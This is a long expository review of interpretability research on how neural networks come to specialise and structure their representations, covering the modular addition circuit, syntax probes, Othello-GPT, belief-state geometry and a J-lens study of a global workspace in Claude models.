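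Both greenhouse readings have a minimum of 0 and an average of 4.5, so subtracting the average makes each minimum −4.5. With both weights equal to 1, the right side is 20.25 + 20.25 = 40.5. If every pair of readings occurs, the lowest sum is −9 and the left side is its square, 81. This is larger than 40.5, so separate neurons use less energy.

Now suppose extreme combinations of temperature and moisture never occur. Removing the three pairs nearest each corner of the 10-by-10 grid of readings, such as (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), makes the lowest sum −7 and the left side 49, so the variables still get separate neurons. Removing six pairs at each corner makes the lowest sum −6 and the left side 36, and the most efficient representation then mixes the two variables. The averages are the same for the full grid and both reduced grids, and the correlation is zero in each.

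If the data include every combination of the variables' extreme values, the best representation keeps the variables separate, however strongly they are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this condition in linear networks, including a case where deleting one data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed.

Experiments also tested the idea in nonlinear networks, where the theorem doesn't apply. In one task, an image had a single lit pixel, and the network reported the pixel's region and its position within that region. With limits on activity and weights, the hidden neurons separated these two variables when the two were independent. Removing corner combinations from the training data caused far more mixing than adding correlations that made the variables equally dependent but kept every corner. Removing the combinations along the diagonal didn't cause mixing.

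This theory may also explain why Yang and colleagues found specialised neurons in recurrent networks that used softplus but not in those that used tanh. Unlike softplus activations, tanh activations can be negative, so a tanh network can mix variables without needing a larger constant to keep its activations from going negative. Saha and colleagues could still separate some functions in tanh networks along directions in activation space. Limits on activity may therefore affect whether functions line up with individual neurons more than whether they can be separated at all.

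### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can have a similar effect. A tangled network may produce the right output by adding an unwanted signal in one place and cancelling it in another, and noise makes the cancellation inexact.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to compute four unrelated curves, one for each of four inputs. The networks had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, they added random noise to every hidden neuron, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. With α = 0, all neurons are equally noisy. With α = 1, the noise resembles the Poisson-like variability of real neurons, whose variance grows in proportion to their firing rate. With α = 2, the noise's typical size is proportional to |h|.

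Without noise, or with α = 0, the networks mixed the four inputs. With α = 1 or 2, the connections split into four groups, one for each curve. But a linear network without constants still mixed the inputs, even with α = 2.

The greenhouse example suggests why. If the noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of 10% of its activation, the average squared errors in the two device signals add up to 0.57 in the tidy version and 0.975 in the mixed one. If activations could be negative, the mixed version would not need its constant, and its error would also be 0.57. (Qian and colleagues used a softer limit that divides negative totals by ten.)

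For a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the average squared error by

σ² × Σ w² |h|^α,

where σ sets the noise level and the sum runs over every outgoing weight w of every hidden neuron. With α = 0, this is ordinary weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that did not produce modules. Qian and colleagues added up the same expression across layers as an approximation for deeper networks, and used it as a penalty with no noise. With α = 1 or 2, the networks again split into four groups. A penalty on activity alone also worked but left some neurons permanently inactive. Multiplying activity by the outgoing weights avoids this, because a neuron with very weak outgoing weights pays almost nothing for being active.

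Dropout fits the same formula with α = 2, because silencing a neuron with probability p causes an average squared disturbance of p × h². Dropout also produced modular connections in this task, so redundant copies of neurons may not fully explain the higher clusterability that Filan and colleagues found with dropout.

More noise made networks more modular but less accurate. The number of training examples the penalty required also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. If tracing one curve takes ten examples, the network would need roughly 2 × 10² = 200 examples for two inputs and 4 × 10⁴ = 40,000 for four. If it were given the correct pairing of inputs and outputs, it could learn all the curves from about ten examples.

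Networks trained with the penalty tolerated noise better than networks trained with weight decay, provided they had enough data to become modular. The gains in generalisation came from a different experiment, in which the researchers built separate modules for two inputs before training and used only weight decay. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function from examples where the inputs had the same sign and predict its values where the signs differed. The modular networks usually did about as well on the new region as on the old one, while fully connected networks did much worse. Roughly two or three networks in 20 learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed elsewhere.

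This advantage depended on the modular network having the same structure as the function, which adds one contribution from each input and then transforms the total. The experiment doesn't show that noise or the penalty would give an ordinary network the same ability. A network that had to discover the modules would also need examples that cover the inputs densely, which would leave it less to extrapolate.

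### Competition between groups of neurons

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer into groups before training without assigning them functions. For each image, they kept the group with the strongest activity on and set the others to zero. Only the winning group in that layer then learned from the classification error on that image.

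Left alone, one group might win a little more often, learn more and end up winning every time. The researchers prevented this with a penalty that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probabilities are spread. They turned the groups' activity into probabilities of winning, and added to the loss

average entropy for each image − entropy of the average probabilities.

With four groups, entropy ranges from 0 to about 1.39. If the winner for each image is certain and all groups win equally often, the penalty is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, the best possible value. The penalty is 0 if one group always wins (0 − 0) or if all four groups have equal chances on every image (1.39 − 1.39).

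On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the network with competing groups reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The identity of the winning group carried 0.65 nats of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 for the most active quarter of the same layer in the ordinary network. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance, even though the class labels were not used to choose the winner.

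In a version trained with the same penalty but with every group left on, the groups also came to prefer particular classes. However, they did not work reliably when only the winner stayed on, because each had learned to depend on the others. Sparse training made each group work without the others, but the groups then worked less well together. In one run, turning on all the groups reduced accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%. When two layers had competing groups, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%.

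Ablation gives more mixed evidence of specialisation. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often on it, then removed one group at a time. In the earlier of two layers, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on a group's own classes and 11.4 on others, a gap of 11.0. The gap was almost as large, at 10.6, in the ordinary network when it was divided into groups in the same way. The advantage was clearer in the later layer, where the gap was 18.2 with their method and 6.8 without it. The method also worked in two other image architectures, but they left language models to future work.

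### Causes in language models

In the language models that Han and colleagues studied, different neurons mattered most for language and for different kinds of reasoning. The training loss did not penalise neuron activity, so the researchers concluded that functional specialisation does not require pressure to save energy, whatever role that pressure plays in brains.

This is compatible with the experiments on limited activity, which measured something else. Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues asked whether a network separates variables that are all present in every input. Han and colleagues compared the neurons that matter for different tasks, usually in different prompts. A neuron may matter for arithmetic but not for a story about someone's feelings because the story contains nothing it responds to. The feed-forward neurons in the models Han and colleagues tested can also have negative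 activations, so the argument about larger constants doesn't apply directly.

Han and colleagues suggest that language models specialise to avoid interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics, all at once. If these computations share neurons, their signals may interfere with each other, as in Minsky's argument for separate neurons. The computations may also interfere during learning, when an update that improves one ability makes another worse.

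The explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture, because the researchers examined finished models and did not vary the amount of interference during training. One test would be to measure how often training updates for different pairs of abilities conflict, and check whether the pairs that conflict most end up with the most separate neurons.

The idea is close to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's account of genes that must produce new patterns without losing old ones. Text also resembles a set of modularly varying goals, since one passage combines grammar with physics and the next combines grammar with arithmetic. But the retina experiments changed the goal between generations, while a language model usually learns from many kinds of text at the same time. The other causes are harder to extend to language models. Standard transformer training doesn't penalize long connections, and weight decay,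 which is common in that training, did not produce modules in Qian and colleagues' small networks.

Han and colleagues also argue that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because it appears in both brains and language models despite their different origins. But the two cases are not independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote. People tend to write about arithmetic, physical objects and feelings in different contexts, so the models' divisions may come partly from how human writing is organised.

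## How networks encode relations and the structure of a task

Even cleanly separated modules may store their contents in no particular order. To find out whether a network's states are structured, researchers study the geometry of those states, looking for directions that represent a property and for distances and angles that match relations in the data.

### What a probe can prove

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record its activations and train the probe on them, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, training the probe means finding a direction in activation space and a cut-off along it.

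High accuracy may only show that the probe has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word can score well by memorising one label per word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

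| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises far more random labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer is slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

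A control task must preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

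Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective by this measure, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information that helps a probe predict random labels.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, as Saha and colleagues found with motion and colour. A stronger test is to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the network's output changes to match.

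### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of a structured computation is for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned.

The method is easier to follow modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2. Each number becomes an angle, with 72 degrees per step, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. The number 3 becomes 216 degrees, with a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The number 4 becomes 288 degrees, with a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

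cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59.

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The network never has to subtract 5, because going past 360 degrees returns to the start of the circle.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate. If γ is the candidate's angle, the score is

cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ = cos(α + β − γ),

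which reaches its maximum of 1 when the candidate is correct. The network repeats the whole calculation with other step sizes and adds up the scores. The table shows this for 3 + 4 modulo 5.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 degrees per step | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 144 degrees per step | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

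The second step size widens the gap between the correct answer and the runner-up from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra step sizes matter much more modulo 113, because with only one step size the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. The network relied on five, and if they all count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the runner-up about 2.6.

A neuron that adds up weighted inputs can't multiply two sines exactly. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention and feed-forward layers approximate the products, and that most neurons each use a single step size. These neurons therefore fall into groups that do the same calculation, each with a different step size.

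Several tests support this account. The final layers read almost entirely from ten directions in the feed-forward activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five step sizes. The formulas above explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along these directions. Interventions made the case much stronger than probing alone could. Removing the five step sizes from the computation reduced accuracy to chance, while removing everything at other step sizes slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on new pairs to about a fifth of its original value.

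The network first memorised its training data, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five step sizes present, and again with those five removed. They found that the circular method had been forming gradually before the sudden rise, which came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without regularisation, their networks did not grok.

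Later work found the same method elsewhere but also showed that training can produce other results. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits. Plain networks with one hidden layer used about half as many step sizes as the modulus (56 for modulo 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations and noted that this use of sines and cosines is specific to modular addition.

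### Sentences as trees

Language has no such exact formula, but linguists can draw a sentence's grammar as a tree. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether distances between a model's word vectors match distances in that tree. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) gives the formula:

distance between words i and j ≈ ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖².

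Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words, and the tree distance is the number of branches between them. The probe learns one matrix, B, and uses it for every sentence.

In "dogs chase small cats", the verb connects to "dogs" and "cats", and "cats" connects to "small". Suppose B places "chase" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "small" at (0, 1, 1). The squared distance between "dogs" and "small" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals the number of branches between them in the tree. The same is true of every other pair. Squaring makes this possible because each branch can have its own direction at right angles to the others. An algorithm can then recover the tree by connecting words that are close together.

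Structural probes fit models such as BERT, an early transformer, well enough to suggest that these models encode much of a sentence's syntax tree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that one such probe, applied to a multilingual version of BERT, could reconstruct the tree distances between words in every language tested, although the model had received no grammatical labels. The fit also depended on the scheme linguists used to draw the trees, with BERT and ELMo matching one better than another in most languages. The geometry of the models' representations may therefore only resemble either scheme.

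Distances alone also miss part of a sentence's meaning. The distances between words are the same in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so a distance probe can't distinguish who is chasing whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposes a probe that also uses the direction between two word vectors, which can indicate the type of relation and which way it runs. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this approach. All these probes show only that the information can be decoded, so researchers would still need interventions to show that the models use it.

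### Roles and pairs

Smolensky's tensor products distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs" by binding each word to a role. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), Tom McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks use anything similar. They trained a second network to approximate the vectors that recurrent networks had produced for whole sequences, using only a sum of items bound to roles such as positions in the sequence.

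The approximation was very close for networks that had learned to compress artificial sequences and then reconstruct them. This was evidence that training could produce the kind of representations Smolensky had to design by hand. But the researchers concluded that the tasks then used to train sentence representations might not be enough to produce robust structure. Reconstructing a sequence requires a network to keep track of which item was where, but many sentence tasks can be solved with shortcuts that don't require this.

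Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models from the Pythia and LLaMA families keep track of which properties belong to which objects. For example, when a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, a model has to remember which colour belongs to which shape. They concluded that the model links each colour to its shape by adding one vector, which they call a binding ID, to its representations of both "green" and "square", and a different one to those of "blue" and "circle". If this is right, swapping the binding IDs on the two colours should make the model treat the square as blue.

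They used causal interventions of this general kind, so their evidence goes beyond decoding. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the two families. Binding IDs also occupy a continuous space, and the closer two IDs are, the harder they are to tell apart. This suggests that a model could confuse which colour belongs to which object even if it represents each object and colour clearly.

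Binding IDs avoid the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", because each pair can have its own tag. They also need fewer neurons than tensor products, since adding a tag doesn't require more. However, a tag records only that two things belong together, so a model would also need a way to represent which one loves the other.

### A board that nobody described

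A board game has a definite state that researchers can check, whereas grammar trees are a linguist's description of text. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The model saw only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", without the rules or a picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

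Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to decode the board from the activations, and changing the decoded board changed the model's predictions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes also work if they classify each square as mine, yours or empty, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, instead of black, white or empty. Li and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the representation as "nonlinear in an essential way".

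Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A disc is black when m × s = 1 and white when m × s = −1. No weighted sum of m and s can separate the two cases, so a linear probe for black and white can fail even when the network stores m perfectly. The network's representation of the board looked disorganised because the researchers were using the wrong variables, as in the sum-and-difference greenhouse example.

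With the linear version, the researchers could also change the board in the model's activations simply by adding or subtracting vectors, and the model's moves changed accordingly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained a probe to turn 512 activations into 192 scores, three for each square, and found that linear probes succeeded even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

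An ordinary probe learns those 192 directions separately, even though "mine on D3" and "mine on E3" share a colour. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that tensor products of square vectors and colour vectors capture this shared structure. Squares act as roles and colours as fillers, much as in Smolensky's scheme.

The model seems to update its board much less tidily. Under one rule that other researchers extracted, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should become "theirs". A person would learn one rule about flipping lines of discs and apply it anywhere, but the model appears to have many local rules like this. A network's states can therefore be well structured even when the computation that produces them isn't well structured.

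### Tracking hidden causes

Text and games both leave much of the underlying situation unstated. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent this kind of hidden information. They generated training data from a process with three hidden states that produces one of three symbols at each step.

An observer who knows the rules of the process can track the probability that it is in each state. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted together as a point in a triangle with a corner for each state. For example, suppose all three states are equally likely, and a symbol appears 80% of the time in the first state and 10% in each of the others. After the observer sees that symbol, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the point moves towards the first corner.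 For one process, called Mess3, the points reached by all possible sequences of symbols form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then searched for a linear map from its residual stream to these probabilities. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), showed that the match holds only at the end of the network. Between the attention step and the feed-forward layer, the activations form a different fractal, because attention adds up contributions from past symbols and gives distant ones less weight.

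The next experiments had several hidden processes running at once. A network could track the probability of every combination of their states, or track each process separately. For example, if two hidden switches are independent, an observer can calculate the probability of every combination from the probability that each switch is on. But if the switches are always both on or both off, with equal probability, tracking them separately gives each a 50% chance of being on and loses the fact that they match.

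In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on data from five processes, with three dimensions each. They combined the five outputs into a single arbitrary token, so nothing in the data labelled the separate parts. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The transformer put each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas tracking every combination would have needed 135 to account for the same share.

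Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. The networks trained without weight decay, so that penalty can't explain the separation. When the processes were not truly independent, the networks still separated them early in training and only gradually added dimensions to capture the connections between them. This supports the idea that transformers tend to divide a problem into factors even when doing so makes them somewhat less accurate.

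However, the processes were artificial, and each one's hidden probabilities could be calculated from the probabilities of its next output, so the geometry doesn't show that the network tracked more than it needed for its next prediction. Evidence from real language models is less direct. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives predictions from the hypothesis that models represent text by adding up vectors for basic features, and tests them with sparse autoencoders. It predicts that some broad features will disappear as the learned dictionary grows but return when it grows further, and the researchers found instances of this.

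### Two networks that draw the same skull

These results suggest that ordinary training can produce orderly representations, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that it often doesn't, even when a network's outputs are perfect. They call the problem a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if concepts that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, where each concept has one mechanism and can change without disturbing the others.

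The main experiment compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron's activations across these pixels also form a picture, so a person can look through the network neuron by neuron.

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, though nobody had set out to make a skull. A user chose parents from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew those parents to produce the next generation. To make the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder network as ordinary layers without changing what it computed, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first skull.

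The two networks produced almost identical outputs, but their hidden neurons differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing weights distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations match on observed data but differ under intervention.

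Functions that look mixed in individual neurons may still separate along other directions, as Saha and colleagues' work suggests. Kumar and colleagues considered this objection, and the trained network still looked disordered when they examined activations along their main directions of variation and when they changed the weights in random directions. This weakens the objection, but they did not search for a map that would separate particular features, as Saha and colleagues did.

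The comparison is also unusual because the network trained by gradient descent was given only one picture, so nothing in its training favored a structure that could produce others. The Picbreeder network descended from many earlier images, and symmetry appeared in its ancestry long before the skull. Users also kept changing what they were looking for, much as the goals varied in Kashtan and Alon's simulations. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced more bloated networks. The way the goals changed may therefore matter more than whether the networks were evolved or trained by gradient descent.

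### How far the hypothesis extends

For larger models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behavioural evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4o's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models use separate mechanisms for cases that should share one.

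This is weak evidence, because a model might have a single mechanism for addition but fail to pass it the right numbers when the objects are animals. The examples also involve few trials and old models, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage of the training data could fix the behaviour without unifying the model's internal mechanisms. They may be right, but then outputs alone can't show whether a model has a single mechanism for addition.

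Internal evidence is more useful. Csordás and colleagues found networks that had learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs, which is an example of this kind of fracture. Othello-GPT's local rules are another. Kumar and colleagues also cite work on language models that do arithmetic using collections of rules of thumb. When Claude added 36 and 59, for instance, it relied partly on an estimate that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

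Other results count against a general tendency towards fracture. The modular addition network used one method for every pair of numbers, although it first had to clear away its memorised answers. The transformers that tracked five hidden processes kept them in separate subspaces from early in training, which is evidence against entanglement. This is weaker evidence against fracture, because a network could store a process in one subspace but update it with many local rules, as Othello-GPT seems to do. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) returned to the Picbreeder images and found that gradient descent can reach well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. The study covered only plain feed-forward networks.

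Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the hypothesis's original proponents, have since tested remedies and consequences. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley, add a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. They train the main network both to do its task and to make its activations easy to reconstruct, because regular patterns should be easier to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this produced hidden neurons that followed the picture's symmetry more closely.

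They also tested the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a typical run took about 79,000 training steps to generalise. Adding the second network cut the number of steps by a factor of about 12 in the median run. This count covers only the transformer's steps, not the compute used to train the second network. The method has yet to show similar benefits in large language models.

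Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ask whether better representations help networks keep old knowledge when they learn something new. In one experiment, networks that initially compute the absolute value |x| are repeatedly trained to make the slope steeper and then return it to normal, using only positive inputs. Lehman and Stanley check whether the networks still give the right answers for negative inputs.

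In some hand-built networks, a single weight controlled the slope on both sides. These networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, provided the changes in slope were small. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage on images. Training new networks to copy the well-organised representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representations themselves were responsible.

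However, the |x| test measures entanglement more than fracture. A network with one weight for positive inputs and another for negative inputs would be fractured, but it would also remember the negative side perfectly, because training on positive inputs would not change the weight for negative inputs. It would fail a different test, because after learning a steeper slope for positive inputs, it would not extend that slope to negative ones.

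Lehman and Stanley also point out that the same data can have several equally good factorings. Between −1 and 1, |x| matches part of a repeating triangle wave. A network built around the wave would have a weight for its frequency instead of one for the slope, so different changes would be easy for it to learn. The two versions differ only outside that interval, so training data limited to it can't show which is better.

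## Shared workspaces: how specialised parts exchange information

Specialised parts need a way to pass results to each other. For example, to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. If different parts do these jobs, the second part needs the first part's result in a form it can use.

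### A channel and a code

In a transformer, components exchange information through the residual stream, a running vector to which every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output. A component's weights determine which directions in the stream affect it. Suppose an early layer adds (1.8, 2.4) to a two-number stream that is otherwise zero. A later neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 receives 1.08 + 1.92 = 3, while one with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 receives 1.44 − 1.44 = 0, so the early layer's output changes only the first neuron's input.

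Later layers can therefore access almost anything that earlier layers wrote, but the parts don't necessarily share a code. Each pair of parts might use its own private directions, or many parts might read and write in one format. If ten specialised parts all exchange information, they need 90 one-way translations between their private formats, but only 20 translations into and out of a shared one.

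Global workspace theory, which the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, proposes that the brain has a shared channel. Many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time wins entry to a workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. A person can then talk about that information, reason with it and use it in unfamiliar tasks. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed a version of the theory based on neurons. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes entry to the workspace as "ignition", a sudden jump to sustained, widespread activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus.

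The theory explains access to information. Whether access is enough for subjective experience is a separate dispute.

### Reading what a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. People can usually report what is in their workspace, so the researchers began by looking for internal states that a model is disposed to put into words.

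Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a slight change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records the effect of each number in the earlier state on each number in the final state. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

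Here h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and token t. To read a state, the method multiplies it by J(ℓ), rescales the result and applies the model's usual final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Averaging over contexts distinguishes directions that often affect a word's score from those that rarely do. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "eight" by 6 in one context out of a hundred and does nothing in the rest, while a push along another raises the score of "spider" by 1 in half of all contexts. The average effects are 0.06 and 0.5, so the lens links the second direction to "spider" much more strongly than it links the first to "eight".

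Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in the stream, so combining enough of these vectors can produce any state. But only about 25 are usually active at once, so the J-space is the set of states made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most. It is not a subspace, so the maps that Saha and colleagues used to separate functions could not isolate it as a block.

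### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two vectors in the model's state. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, this changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

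To test whether directions outside the J-space would work just as well, the researchers found a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. They swapped each part separately in two tasks. In one, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and named it. In the other, it had to work out an intermediate step.

| | Naming an item | Unstated step |
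|---|---|---|
| J-space share of the concept vector's variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success means that the new item reached the top five outputs in the first task, and that the new answer ranked first in the second. The last row indicates that the remainder had most of its effect by changing the J-space later.

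Another experiment tested whether several processes can use the same vector. The researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries and none of 48 for numbers. The evidence for a general broadcast format is therefore much stronger for some concepts than for others.

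### What bypasses the J-space

The swaps had no effect on some tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made Sonnet 4.5 say that a Spanish passage was in French and give "Bonjour" as its language's word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in every version of the task, so a concept can be in the J-space without a particular task depending on it.

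The contrast was sharper for line lengths. When the model continued a text, it broke lines at roughly the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently had the information in both tasks, but represented it in the J-space only when asked for it.

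The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The model did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but its performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

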